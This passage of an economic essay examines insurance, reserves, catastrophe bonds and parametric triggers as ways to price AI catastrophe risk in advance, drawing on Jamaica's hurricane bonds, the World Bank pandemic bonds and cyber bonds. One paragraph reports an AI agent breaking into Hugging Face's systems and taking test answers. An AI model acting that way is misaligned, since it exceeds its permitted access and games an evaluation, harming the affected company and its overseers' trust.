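# Insurance, bonds, reserves and inspections that act before an AI catastrophe

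## Why payment after the event fails, and what can be charged before it

Most legal systems make whoever causes accidental harm pay damages afterwards, often through an insurer. Other arrangements commit money or require a check before anything goes wrong. They include insurance that pays out on a measured event, bonds whose buyers lose their money in a disaster, compulsory reserves, refundable deposits, warranties, mandatory inspections and charges on the risk itself. Governments and insurers have long used several of these against hurricanes, nuclear accidents and boiler explosions. Economists and lawyers now propose them for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because a bad enough accident could cost more than any company owns.

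US policy on AI relies largely on payment after harm occurs. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts in the article are less sure, because few precedents settle who owes what when an AI agent does damage, and both the developer and the customer who deploys a model shape its behavior.

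### How liability deters

Damages compensate victims, and they also give firms an incentive to prevent harm they would have to pay for. That incentive depends on the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss in a year multiplied by its size. A firm will spend on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. Spending more than that would cost more than it is worth, both to the firm and to everyone else. Officials don't have to work out which precautions are worthwhile, because the firm has an incentive to do it itself.

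This reasoning holds only if the firm can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the standard account of what happens when it cannot. Write x for what the firm spends on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident given that care, and h for the harm. The best level of care for society makes the sum

x + p(x)h

as small as possible. But a firm with assets y can lose no more than y, whatever the court awards. It therefore minimises

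x + p(x) · min(h, y),

where min(h, y) means the smaller of the two. If y is at least h, the two sums are the same and the firm takes the right amount of care. If y is below h, the firm takes too little, and the poorer it is the less it takes. Someone with $30,000 treats a judgment of $100,000 exactly like a judgment of $30,000. Economists call such a party judgment-proof: it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause, and so too little reason to prevent it.

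The shortfall also distorts the decision whether to start a risky activity. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build the plant only because most of the possible loss would fall on other people.

### A developer with too little to lose

Courts could seize only $50bn from a hypothetical AI developer that has a 1% chance each year of causing $500bn of harm. A precaution costing $2bn a year would halve that chance.

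| Yearly figures | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm | 1% | 0.5% |
| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $2bn |
| Expected loss to society | $5bn | $2.5bn |
| Society's total cost | $5bn | $4.5bn |
| Developer's expected payment | $0.5bn | $0.25bn |
| Developer's total cost | $0.5bn | $2.25bn |

The precaution costs $2bn a year and saves society $2.5bn, so the developer should take it. Under liability alone, it saves the developer only $0.25bn a year, so the developer doesn't take it. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $400bn at stake.

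That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the court considers due. Shavell showed that this gives a poor firm a stronger incentive to take care, because due care frees it from liability altogether. If courts treated the $2bn precaution as due care, the developer would avoid the whole $0.5bn by taking it. The break-even point would fall to $200bn of assets, still four times what this developer has.

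The example's conclusion holds even for a developer with more than twice the assumed $50bn. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had $131bn on hand and roughly $800bn of commitments to buy computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Among non-bank companies, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more cash at the end of June, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). Even if victims could collect all $131bn ahead of the suppliers of computing power, the precaution would be worth about $0.66bn a year to a firm in that position.

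Cristian Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, expected to find that AI firms' thin assets were the main problem, but changed his mind. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly survive a $20bn judgment, while many start-ups could not. Trout gives more weight to the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that one firm pays for and its rivals then use. He doesn't think the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash against an accident.

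However, the $20bn is Trout's estimate of the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. An AI catastrophe could cost more, and damages of $500bn would come close to the total assets of even very large firms. His stronger point is that the simple model counts only present assets and leaves out future profits, which owners also lose in a bankruptcy and which should make them more careful. The model also leaves out the race between companies, which makes owners less careful. A scheme that corrects the financial incentives may still fail to influence managers who think that falling behind is the greater danger. But a yearly bill is harder to ignore than a court judgment that will probably never come, which is a reason to charge in advance even when the firm is rich.

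### Requiring assets or insurance

If firms have too little at stake, a government can require them to have more. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares barring anyone whose assets fall below a set amount with letting them make up the shortfall through liability insurance.

An asset requirement keeps out the people with the least to lose, who would have taken the least care, but it doesn't change how much care the others take. It also keeps out some people who should be let in. Shavell pointed out in 1986 that a $2 million asset rule would shut out the owner of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected loss of only $100,000, even if the owner would gladly pay that $100,000. The best requirement is therefore always lower than the possible harm. When the requirement is close to the possible harm,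 lowering it slightly admits people who already have almost the right incentives, so little is lost by letting them in.

The example developer already has $50bn, so a requirement of that much or less changes nothing. A requirement of $400bn would make the precaution worth taking, but the developer would have to raise another $350bn or close. It now imposes an expected loss of $5bn a year, so closing it makes society poorer if its work is worth more than that.

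Compulsory insurance turns the expected loss into a regular premium. Someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of doing $1m of harm faces an expected liability of only $1,000. If the law makes that person buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. If the insurer can observe the person's care and price accordingly, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected liability for someone without insurance. Shavell proved that the best insurance requirement beats the best asset requirement when insurers can observe care.

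Where they cannot, insurance may make matters worse through moral hazard, which means that people have less reason to take care once someone else bears the loss. The familiar form arises because the insurer pays the claim. Another form affects people whom a judgment would ruin with or without insurance, because the premium reduces what they have to lose. Someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has only $170,000 left to lose, and takes less care for that reason alone.

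Suppose the developer in the example must be able to pay the full $500bn from its own assets and a fairly priced policy together. If the insurer can verify the precaution, taking it cuts the developer's yearly cost of risk from $5bn to $2.5bn, so the developer takes it. If the insurer cannot verify it, the premium is about $4.5bn whether or not the developer takes the precaution. After paying the premium, the developer has about $45.5bn left to lose, and the precaution is worth $0.23bn to it, slightly less than with no insurance. If that policy instead paid the whole $500bn from the first dollar, the precaution would be worth nothing to the developer.

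Insurance can still help when the premium doesn't reflect how careful a firm is, because it makes people pay for taking part in a risky activity. Shavell gives an example in which an activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, whatever precautions anyone takes. Some people gain 5 from it and others gain 15. The expected harm is 10, so only the second group should take part. Without insurance, people with assets under 50 expect to lose less than 5, so all of them go ahead. Compulsory full cover costs 10 and stops only those who gain 5. A rule requiring assets of at least 50 would stop them too, but it would also exclude people who gain 15 and own less than 50, while insurance admits anyone who can pay 10.

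Premiums can also keep people out of useful activities if they cannot pay before the activity earns them anything. Firms are less likely to be shut out because they can borrow against future profits. Shavell concludes that full compulsory cover is desirable for firms whose insurers can observe how much care they take. His argument applies only to harm done to strangers. Customers who understand a product's risks can refuse to buy it or pay less for it, and Shavell (2002), in *Minimum Asset Requirements*, found that asset requirements then do more harm than good.

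An AI developer that raises tens of billions from investors could afford the $4.5bn, but finding a seller would be harder. Trout put the spare capital behind all American property and casualty insurance at about $1.1tn, so a single $500bn policy would tie up nearly half of it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers moving away from AI. If the example developer bought $20bn of cover on top of its own $50bn, from an insurer that could see everything it did, the precaution would be worth about $0.35bn a year, well below its $2bn cost.

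### Too little money, too late, or beyond repair

Lack of money is only one reason later payment fails, but it is the easiest to find and can arise without a catastrophe. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) identifies this problem in AI legal services, where the providers are often young companies with limited funds and contracts that cap what they owe. At a much larger scale, Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16tn, and includes a proposal to make the leading AI companies jointly liable for whatever one of them cannot pay. Pooling liability increases the amount available to pay claims and gives each company a reason to watch the others, but that amount is still limited.

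Payment after the event can also fail because of delay, even when the responsible firm has plenty of money. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to reporting recounted in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026), OpenAI did not realise that it was responsible for nearly a week, by which time Hugging Face had gone to the FBI. The known damage was slight, as the agent took answers to a test, but nobody could say who ought to pay. Porcaro proposes settling that question by drawing on the old law on ultrahazardous activities, which are those that stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out.

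Courts might settle such points, but only one case at a time. Weil (2024), the strongest advocate of liability among these writers, accepts in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that litigation may be too slow and wants legislatures to fix the rules in advance. He argues that the expectation of paying shapes a company's decisions, and that this expectation can exist long before the first judgment. He is right about deterrence, but liability does less for a hospital or a bank that needs money the week its systems fail, and a long case gives the defendant time to move assets out of reach. Lawsuits are also a wasteful way to deliver money. Shavell cites an American survey in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid.

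Payment after the event also fails when harm is unrecoverable, either because no payment can undo it or because nobody is left to pay or be paid. Weil observes that a large enough disaster would leave no working legal system to enforce a judgment. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem". Richer defendants and faster courts would not solve it. The only spending worthwhile here is on making the harm less likely, and the firm has to bear the cost of the risk before the harm occurs.

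Weil's remedy is to charge firms extra damages after a near miss, an incident with small or repairable harm that shows a much larger harm was possible. Courts would still be in charge, and firms would pay before the catastrophe. The remedy depends on a near miss happening first, and in *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that where warnings are unlikely, developers would still have too little reason to take care.

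### What can be charged beforehand

A scheme that acts in advance can do three things, and its supporters do not always say which they mean. It can transfer a loss, so that someone other than the victim bears it. It can price risk, so that the firm pays for the danger it creates whether or not anything happens. It can also deter, which requires that the firm pay less when it is more careful. A public fund that paid the example developer's victims $500bn from taxes would transfer the loss, but would not price the risk or deter the developer. A flat fee of $5bn a year would price the risk correctly and might persuade the developer to leave the business. If the developer stayed, however, it would still skip the precaution, because the fee would be the same with or without it.

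Some of the arrangements began as ways to move money quickly after a disaster. Parametric insurance pays when a measured event occurs, such as a storm's air pressure dropping below a set level, with no assessment of the damage. Investors in a catastrophe bond put up money at the start, earn a high return while no defined disaster occurs, and lose some or all of their money if one does.

Other instruments commit the firm's own money, or its industry's. A compulsory reserve is money that a firm must set aside as it operates. In some insurance pools, members also owe a retrospective premium, which falls due only after one of them has an accident. A surety bond is a third party's promise to pay if the firm fails in a duty, with a right to recover the money from the firm afterwards. An assurance bond is a deposit equal to the cost of the worst plausible damage, which the firm gets back as it shows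 the activity to be safer. A warranty is the seller's promise, made at the time of sale, to pay if the product falls short of a stated standard.

Two other tools, inspection triggers and advance risk charges, address the risk itself. An inspection trigger requires an inspection when a warning sign appears. For AI, the sign might be a near miss or a model reaching a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards. An advance risk charge is a regular payment for expected harm, owed even if the harm never happens. In 2024, Trout proposed a version in which the government collects the charge from AI developers and sets the amount by surveying experts about the risk.

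Schemes as different as a hurricane bond and a boiler inspection can be compared by what triggers them, who pays and when, what share of the possible harm the price covers, and whether that price depends on how careful the firm is. For the example developer under liability alone, a court judgment triggers the payment, the developer pays perhaps years after the harm, and the price covers a tenth of that harm. Taking care changes the price by $0.25bn a year. A scheme added to liability would have to make the precaution worth at least another $1.75bn.

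## World Bank bonds for hurricanes in Jamaica and for pandemics

Since 2021 the World Bank has sold catastrophe bonds that protect Jamaica against hurricanes. In 2017 it also sold bonds to raise money for poor countries if a pandemic struck. Disasters have since tested both, so there is a record of when they paid, how quickly and at what price.

### How Jamaica's bonds work

A catastrophe bond protects a sponsor, in this case the government of Jamaica. The World Bank issues the bond and signs a separate agreement with Jamaica that works like an insurance policy. Jamaica pays a premium, and the World Bank owes it money if a severe enough hurricane strikes. Investors pay for the bond in full at the start, and their money serves as collateral for the agreement, according to Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2026*, an entry in a trade website's directory of catastrophe bonds. Collateral is money set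 aside in advance to guarantee a promised payment. The investors get their money back when the bond matures unless a qualifying hurricane strikes first, in which case some or all of the money goes to Jamaica.

In the meantime the investors earn interest. In April 2024 the World Bank (2024) priced a $150m bond that paid a benchmark interest rate, a funding margin of 0.19% a year and a risk margin of 7%. The risk margin compensates investors for the chance of losing all the money they put in. Ahmed and Rambarran (2024), in *World Bank should course-correct for more flexible cat bond trigger conditions*, put Jamaica's yearly payments at $10.5m, which is 7% of $150m.

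Jamaica paid a high price for this cover relative to the risk. According to Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2024*, the bond's expected loss was 1.5% a year, or $2.25m. The multiple, which is the risk margin divided by the expected loss, was about 4.7, so Jamaica was paying about $4.70 for each dollar it could expect to receive.

A government may still accept that price, because without the bond it would have to borrow or cut other spending during an emergency. Meenan explains in *Hurricane Beryl* that Jamaica arranges its protection in layers. Savings and pre-arranged loans pay for frequent, smaller disasters. Catastrophe bonds cost more per dollar of cover, so they suit rare and severe ones. Investors like the bonds because hurricanes strike regardless of what stock markets are doing.

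### Payment by air pressure

Most insurance has an indemnity trigger, which means it pays according to the policyholder's losses. Jamaica's bonds have a parametric trigger, which means they pay according to a measurement. Jean-Louis Monnier of Swiss Re, the reinsurer that helped structure the bonds, says in Snape's article *Jamaica's $150 million payout rekindles parametric concerns, but ILS market holds firm* that indemnity triggers are generally better where they are possible. But governments rarely have detailed records of uninsured homes and informal property, and parametric triggers pay faster.

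The drawback of parametric bonds is basis risk, the risk that a bond pays when there is little damage or does not pay when there is much. This can happen because the payout depends on a measurement, such as air pressure, and not on the damage itself. A slow, wet storm might flood half an island without its air pressure ever falling very low.

Jamaica's trigger depends on a storm's path and the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in more intense storms. A grid of 19 boxes covers the island and the surrounding sea, and each box has its own pressure threshold. The bond pays if the storm's centre crosses a box while its pressure is at or below that box's threshold. The smallest payout is 30% of the bond, or $45m on the 2024 bond, and payouts rise to 100% for more intense storms. If a storm crosses several boxes, the payouts can be added together. Artemis' *Hurricane Melissa crosses Jamaica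 cat bond parametric boxes at 892mb* reports that a storm below 900 millibars triggers the full payout in any box.

An outside firm called the calculation agent, rather than Jamaica or the World Bank, decides whether a storm qualifies. After a storm, Jamaica sends the agent a notice, and the agent works out the payout from the storm's path and pressure. For the 2024 bond, the agent was AIR Worldwide, a risk-modelling company, and the measurements came from the US National Hurricane Center. The World Bank transfers the money once the agent's report is ready, according to its *Case Study Jamaica Cat Bond*.

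### Why Beryl paid nothing

Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024, two months after the bond took effect. The storm damaged homes, roads and crops, and the government declared the whole island a disaster area, but the bond paid nothing. Artemis' early analysis, *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, found that the storm had crossed two boxes, with thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars. The storm's pressure was 959 millibars when it was closest to the island, too high for a payout in either box, and then rose. A neighbouring box had a threshold of 960, so a small change of course might have triggered a payout.

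Meenan calculates that the bond would have paid out at least $45m if Beryl had passed 15km further north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower. Robert Muir-Wood of Moody's gave a much narrower margin of one or two millibars in Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond, delivering a big win* (2024). Muir-Wood's figure is hard to reconcile with the thresholds Artemis reported, which fit Meenan's well.

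Ahmed and Rambarran, writing for a group of finance ministers from countries vulnerable to climate change, blamed the outcome on the bond's design, arguing that a rigid trigger protects investors and leaves the country exposed. They wanted the World Bank to combine measurements with judgments, such as a government's declaration of emergency, as it already does in one of its emergency credit lines. World Bank officials replied in Fortune that a bond costs more if it pays out more often. Michael Bennett, who runs the bank's structured finance, said the trigger was a central term of the bond and was never hidden.

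The damage figures support the World Bank's position. Meenan puts the total cost of Beryl at about $200m, or 1.1% of Jamaica's yearly output. Relative to the size of the economy, Beryl was roughly the fifth most costly storm in 25 years, which suggests that losses of that size occur about once every five years. The bond's threshold was meant for losses expected about once in 42 years. Twenty-five years is a short record for judging rare storms, but the gap is wide. Jamaica could also draw on other money, including $26.9m from an insurance pool of Caribbean governments and a $207m credit line. Meenan concludes that Beryl was not a case of basis risk, because the bond was never meant for a storm of that size.

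The critics' case is stronger on cost. Jamaica's cover cost about 60% more per dollar than under its first bond, in 2021, for which donors had paid the premiums. A looser trigger would have raised the price further. A government that wants money for moderate storms can usually get it more cheaply by saving or arranging a loan.

### Why Melissa paid everything

Hurricane Melissa struck south-western Jamaica on 28 October 2025. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025) estimated its central pressure at landfall at 892 millibars, low enough to release the full $150m whichever box it crossed. The storm's pressure was still about 921 millibars when it left the north coast, so the bond would probably have paid in full even if the landfall estimate had been too low.

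AIR Worldwide confirmed the payout nine days after landfall, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026). Artemis reported that Jamaica expected the money by 1 December, less than five weeks after the storm. The process was fast partly because Jamaica's trigger uses storm-track data available within hours, while some older bonds relied on tracks that meteorologists took weeks to release and sometimes revised. Jamaica's chief fiscal economist later said that the payout had funded the restoration of electricity (Evans, *Jamaica's parametric cat bond payout funded electricity restoration*, 2026).

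Jamaica had by then paid roughly $16m in premiums for about 18 months of cover, and it got back more than nine times as much. But the World Bank (2025) estimated the physical damage at $8.8bn, or 41% of the country's yearly output, and the bond covered only 1.7% of that damage. The money was useful because it came early and did not have to be repaid, though it was too little to pay for rebuilding.

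In May 2026 the World Bank (2026) priced a replacement worth $200m, which matures in May 2030. Its terms differ from those of the bond that paid out:

| | 2024 bond | 2026 bond |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $150m | $200m |
| Hurricane seasons covered | Four | Four |
| Yearly chance of any payout | 2.34% | 3.86% |
| Expected loss a year | 1.5% | 2.48% |
| Risk margin a year | 7% | 6.75% |
| Multiple | 4.7 | 2.7 |
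| Investors | 15 | 25 |
| Calculation agent | AIR Worldwide | Moody's RMS |

Investors accepted a lower margin for a higher stated risk six months after others had lost their whole stake. Some of the change may reflect the new risk modeller, since two firms can rate the same storms differently. Even so, the full loss did not deter buyers. Monnier called the $150m loss small for a market of roughly $55bn and said investors had accepted it as part of the business.

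### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank's other experiment, bonds for pandemics, was a response to the Ebola outbreak that swept West Africa in 2014. The outbreak killed more than 11,000 people, and foreign help came late. Jim Yong Kim, a doctor who was then the World Bank's president, wanted money to be ready before the next outbreak. In 2017 he promised that "with the first case, we have a bunch of cash" to send out (Alloway 2020, *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped*).

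The result was the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which was launched in 2016 and had two funds. A committee led by donor countries could spend the cash fund at its discretion. The insurance fund would pay up to $425m, but only if an outbreak met fixed conditions. Donors paid the premiums, and the payouts would go to the world's poorest countries and the agencies working there.

The insurance came partly from bonds, as in Jamaica, and partly from swaps. Under the swaps, the reinsurers Munich Re and Swiss Re promised to pay on the same conditions in return for a regular fee. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) sets out how both were split into two classes:

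| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225m | $95m |
| Swaps | $50m | $55m |
| Diseases | Pandemic flu, coronaviruses | Ebola and related viruses, coronaviruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
| Share payable for a coronavirus | One-sixth | All |
| Most it could pay for a coronavirus | $45.84m | $150m |

GlobalCapital gives the returns as 6.5% a year above Libor, a benchmark interest rate at the time, for Class A and 11.1% for Class B. Alloway's figures are 6.9% and 11.5%. Class B paid more because its triggers were easier to meet. Demand was strong enough for the World Bank to set the returns well below its first guidance to investors (World Bank 2017).

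Every disease had its own conditions. Pandemic flu needed at least 5,000 confirmed infections within 42 days. For Ebola, at least 20 people had to die in each of two countries within a set period, and deaths had to be growing at a rate fixed by a formula. Covid-19 had to meet all of these conditions:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- The rolling total of cases was at least 250.
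- At least 250 people had died in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Confirmed cases made up more than 20% of all cases.
- Cases in the borrowing countries were growing exponentially, in the judgment of AIR Worldwide, again the calculation agent.

### Ebola in Congo and then Covid-19

Ebola broke out twice in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, and the second outbreak became one of the worst on record. GlobalCapital counted 2,169 deaths and 3,243 cases during the outbreak, and the final toll was almost 2,300. The pandemic bonds paid out nothing, and investors kept collecting interest, because the virus had not killed 20 people in a second country. The rule required international spread, but an effective response would stop the virus before it crossed a border.

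The cash fund did pay, sending $11.4m for the first of the two outbreaks and $50m for the second. The World Bank reports that transfers took only days once the committee had agreed. For an outbreak that was deadly but mostly inside one country, a committee with cash available was more useful than a formula, even though the formula was backed by more than twice as much money ($150m from Class B, the only class that covered Ebola).

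Covid-19 eventually met the conditions for a payment. AIR counted the outbreak from 31 December 2019, so the 12-week wait ruled out any payment before 24 March 2020. By 22 March the World Health Organization had recorded more than 292,000 cases in 187 countries and territories, according to Euromoney. After the wait ended, the outbreak still failed the growth test on data up to 6 April.

The pandemic first passed that test on 31 March, but nobody could know this until the figures up to 13 April were available, because AIR compared each week's cases with those of the week after. AIR dated its report 16 April, by which time almost 150,000 people had died worldwide. On 27 April the committee divided $195.84m among 64 countries, and the last of the money arrived by the end of September.

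The total was $195.84m because Class B paid all of its $150m and Class A paid one-sixth of its $275m, or $45.84m. Bondholders lost $132.5m of this, and the reinsurers paid the other $63.3m. More than half of the $425m could not be paid out because it covered Class A's flu risk.

### What critics and defenders said

Olga Jonas, an economist who worked on pandemics at the World Bank for many years, told Alloway that the triggers had to be late and complicated to make payment unlikely, since investors would not have bought the bonds otherwise. She also questions whether the World Bank needed investors at all, as it already had billions in emergency funds and could borrow cheaply. Jonas (2019), in *Pandemic bonds*, argued that disease surveillance and basic health services would do more, citing World Bank analyses that put their yearly return at 25% to 88%. The facility could not fund either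 because its rules barred spending on preparedness, and a country next to an outbreak got nothing until the disease arrived.

Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the World Bank, called the facility "an embarrassing mistake", according to *The devil’s in the detail*. He also thought the sums were too small to matter compared with the cost of a pandemic.

The World Bank defends the bonds as insurance against a worst case, which an ordinary outbreak was not supposed to trigger. During the Congo outbreak, its adviser Mukesh Chawla told Financial Advisor, in *Investors cash in on Ebola bonds that haven't paid out*, that the facility filled a gap between an initial outbreak and the arrival of large-scale relief. The World Bank also notes that when Covid-19 met the conditions for a payout, the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world total. By that measure,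 the money came early for the people it was meant to help. But reported cases are a weak guide to actual infections where few people can get a test, and it took five more months to hand out all the money.

The insurance was better value than its critics suggest. Donors paid $107.2m in premiums and it returned $195.84m, although only because a once-in-a-century pandemic arrived months before the cover expired in July 2020. If donors had put the premiums into the cash fund instead, they could have spent the money on Ebola from the first week, but they would have had less for Covid-19. Kim maintained that the facility held as much as he could raise at the time. Ivo Menzinger of Swiss Re still thinks arranging money in advance under fixed rules is a sound idea, and expects a second attempt to work better.

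New pandemic bonds would also be harder to sell. Investors bought the first ones partly because they expected the losses to be unrelated to the rest of their holdings, but Covid-19 caused losses on the bonds and in the stock market at the same time. Dirk Schmelzer of Plenum Investments, which owned some of the bonds, said the firm would probably have bought a new series if Covid-19 had been excluded, but the World Bank did not issue one.

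### Why strict triggers are late for an outbreak

A hurricane crosses an island in hours, and an outside agency with no stake in the bond finishes measuring the storm's pressure and path before the relief effort starts. A strict threshold makes payment rarer without delaying it. Melissa's payout would have come just as fast if the full-payout level had been 895 millibars instead of 900.

An outbreak has no such moment, because it starts small and its size depends on when someone counts. Raising the threshold from 20 deaths to 250 makes payment less likely, which investors want, but it also delays any payment until 250 people have died. The delay does more harm as the outbreak grows. If cases double every week, there are about 4,000 times as many after 12 weeks, and money that could have paid to trace every contact in the first month will by then barely pay for supplies at a few hospitals.

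The sponsor could ask for an early trigger instead, but most small outbreaks die out or stay local, so the bonds would pay out often and investors would charge more. Cases are also harder to count than air pressure is to measure, because counting them depends on clinics and laboratories that the poorest countries lack. The requirement that a fifth of cases be confirmed protected investors from false alarms, but it favoured places that could already test.

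So a parametric bond suits harm that arrives all at once and that an outsider can measure. When harm spreads, the bond can help pay for the aftermath, but money to stop the spread has to be available before anyone can be sure there is a catastrophe. Some AI accidents could spread too, for example if harmful software copied itself from one system to another.

### A sponsor that can change the risk

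The bonds transferred losses and put a price on risk, but neither made a disaster less likely. Jamaica cannot weaken a hurricane, and the donors who paid for the pandemic cover did not run the health services that might have contained an outbreak.

Jamaica can reduce storm damage, for example by building stronger houses, and a parametric trigger does not weaken its incentive to do so. The payout depends on the storm's pressure, so Jamaica receives the same amount even if it suffers less damage, whereas an indemnity trigger would pay less. But stronger houses do not lower the price of the coverage, because they do not change the chance that a storm crosses the grid at 940 millibars.

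Unlike Jamaica, an AI developer that sponsored a catastrophe bond could affect whether the event happens. If investors could see that it had taken a precaution, they could accept a lower risk margin. The bond would then deter carelessness, because precautions would save the developer money. But the margin would have to change soon after the developer's precautions did. Jamaica's margin was fixed at sale for nearly four years. On the same terms, a developer that adopted or dropped a precaution in the second year would pay the same margin until it next sold a bond.

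A developer's control over the event also creates moral hazard. Jamaica receives the payout from its bond, but it cannot cause a hurricane. A developer that received money after an accident it caused would have less reason to prevent the accident, so the money should go to the victims, in addition to whatever the developer owes them. The developer would also hold most of the records of what its systems did, and might delay or dispute the report that triggers payment. Ahmed and Rambarran list resistance to manipulation among the features of a good trigger. Jamaica's bond has this feature because Jamaica cannot alter the readings of the US National Hurricane Center. For an AI developer, someone would have to build an equally independent source of measurements.

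Even a well-designed bond would have to be very large. Suppose the example developer, with its 1% yearly chance of causing $500bn of harm, sold bonds for the benefit of victims at the 2.7 multiple of Jamaica's latest bond. Each $1bn of bonds would cost it about $27m a year without the $2bn precaution. The precaution would halve that cost if investors could verify the reduction in risk and kept the same multiple. To supply the $1.75bn a year of incentive that liability fails to provide, the developer would have to sell about $130bn of bonds, more than twice the size of the whole catastrophe-bond market. At the 4.7 multiple of Jamaica's 2024 bond, $75bn would be enough, because the developer saves more by reducing risk when investors charge more to bear it.

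## Catastrophe bonds for cyberattacks and cloud outages

Since 2023 insurers have also sold catastrophe bonds against cyberattacks and computer failures. These bonds are the closest thing to AI risk that investors now trade. The losses are man-made, and one fault can hit thousands of companies on the same day because so many rely on the same few software and cloud providers. Investors also have few past disasters from which to estimate the odds.

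Beazley, a London insurer that sells cyber policies, has bonds that pay it when its own losses are large enough. Hannover Re, a German reinsurer, has a bond that pays it when a cloud outage lasts long enough, regardless of how much the outage costs.

### Beazley's bond

In December 2025 Beazley sold its largest cyber bond, PoleStar Re 2026-1, which provides $300m of cover until the end of 2028. Payouts depend on Beazley's own losses from a single cyber event, an arrangement called an indemnity trigger. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* describes three classes, each of which pays a share of Beazley's losses within a band whose lower limit is called the attachment point.

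| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $140m | $100m | $60m |
| Attachment point | $1bn | $600m | $500m |
| Top of the band | $1.4bn | $1bn | $600m |
| Yearly chance of any payout | 0.98% | 1.81% | 2.33% |
| Expected loss a year | 0.82% | 1.31% | 2.05% |
| Risk margin a year | 7% | 9% | 10.5% |
| Multiple | 8.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |

Suppose one attack cost Beazley $800m. That is above Class C's band, so Class C investors would lose their whole $60m. It is halfway up Class B's band, so Class B investors would lose half their money, or $50m. Class A investors would lose nothing, and Beazley would receive $110m.

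For Class A, Beazley pays investors 7% of $140m, or $9.8m a year. The expected loss is 0.82% of $140m, or about $1.15m. Dividing the payment by the expected loss gives the multiple of 8.5. For all three classes together, Beazley pays $25.1m a year for cover with an expected payout of $3.7m, a multiple of 6.8. Jamaica's latest hurricane bond is slightly riskier than Class C, but its multiple is only 2.7.

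The safest class has the highest multiple, partly because investors tie up their money however remote the risk is, and partly because they can't easily check a modelled chance of less than 1%. If the true risk were twice the model's estimate, Class A's multiple would still be 4.3, while Class C's would fall to 2.6.

### Falling prices in a small market

Beazley paid much more in 2024, when its three bonds of that series had an average multiple of 10.7, according to Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded*, and the average for the latest three classes is 36% lower. The American insurer Chubb's multiple fell from 6.7 to 5.4, even though its newer bond covers losses added up over a year, which should have made it more expensive.

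Gallagher Securities, which arranged Beazley's latest bond, says the extra charge for novelty has disappeared. The rating agency AM Best concluded in April 2026 that the charge had shrunk but might not have disappeared, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. Prices support AM Best's view, since cyber bonds sold in the last quarter of 2025 had an average multiple of about 6.5, compared with 2.4 for catastrophe bonds as a whole.

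AM Best also suggests that Beazley and Chubb got better prices by telling investors more about their policies and models, and that a new sponsor might not get prices as good. An AI developer that kept its safety tests secret would probably pay more for a bond.

Some investors also avoid cyber catastrophe bonds because a large attack could push down share prices just as the bonds lost money, as happened with pandemic bonds during Covid-19. Pain (2024), in *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets*, found this worry in interviews with sponsors, investors and brokers.

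AM Best counted $1.235bn of tradable cyber bonds at the end of 2025, up from $785m a year earlier. The whole catastrophe-bond market stood at $67.6bn in November 2026, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*. By early September 2026, no sponsor had issued a new tradable cyber bond that year (Evans, 2026, *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*). Beazley returned to the market in late November, seeking at least $200m (Artemis, 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*).

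One bad event could cost more than all these bonds could pay. Artemis estimates that a $500m loss for Beazley would mean billions in losses across the industry. The model behind PoleStar Re puts the annual chance of such an event at 2.33%. The $500bn of harm that the example AI developer might cause is about 400 times the size of the cyber-bond market.

### Hannover Re's bond

Hannover Re's Cumulus Re bonds have a parametric trigger. The first, in 2024, was for $13.75m, and Hannover Re renewed it at $20m in 2025 and $35m in 2026 (Artemis' *Hannover Re renews Cumulus Re parametric cloud outage cat bond at $35m*). Each bond lasts about a year and protects Hannover Re against risks it has taken over from other insurers.

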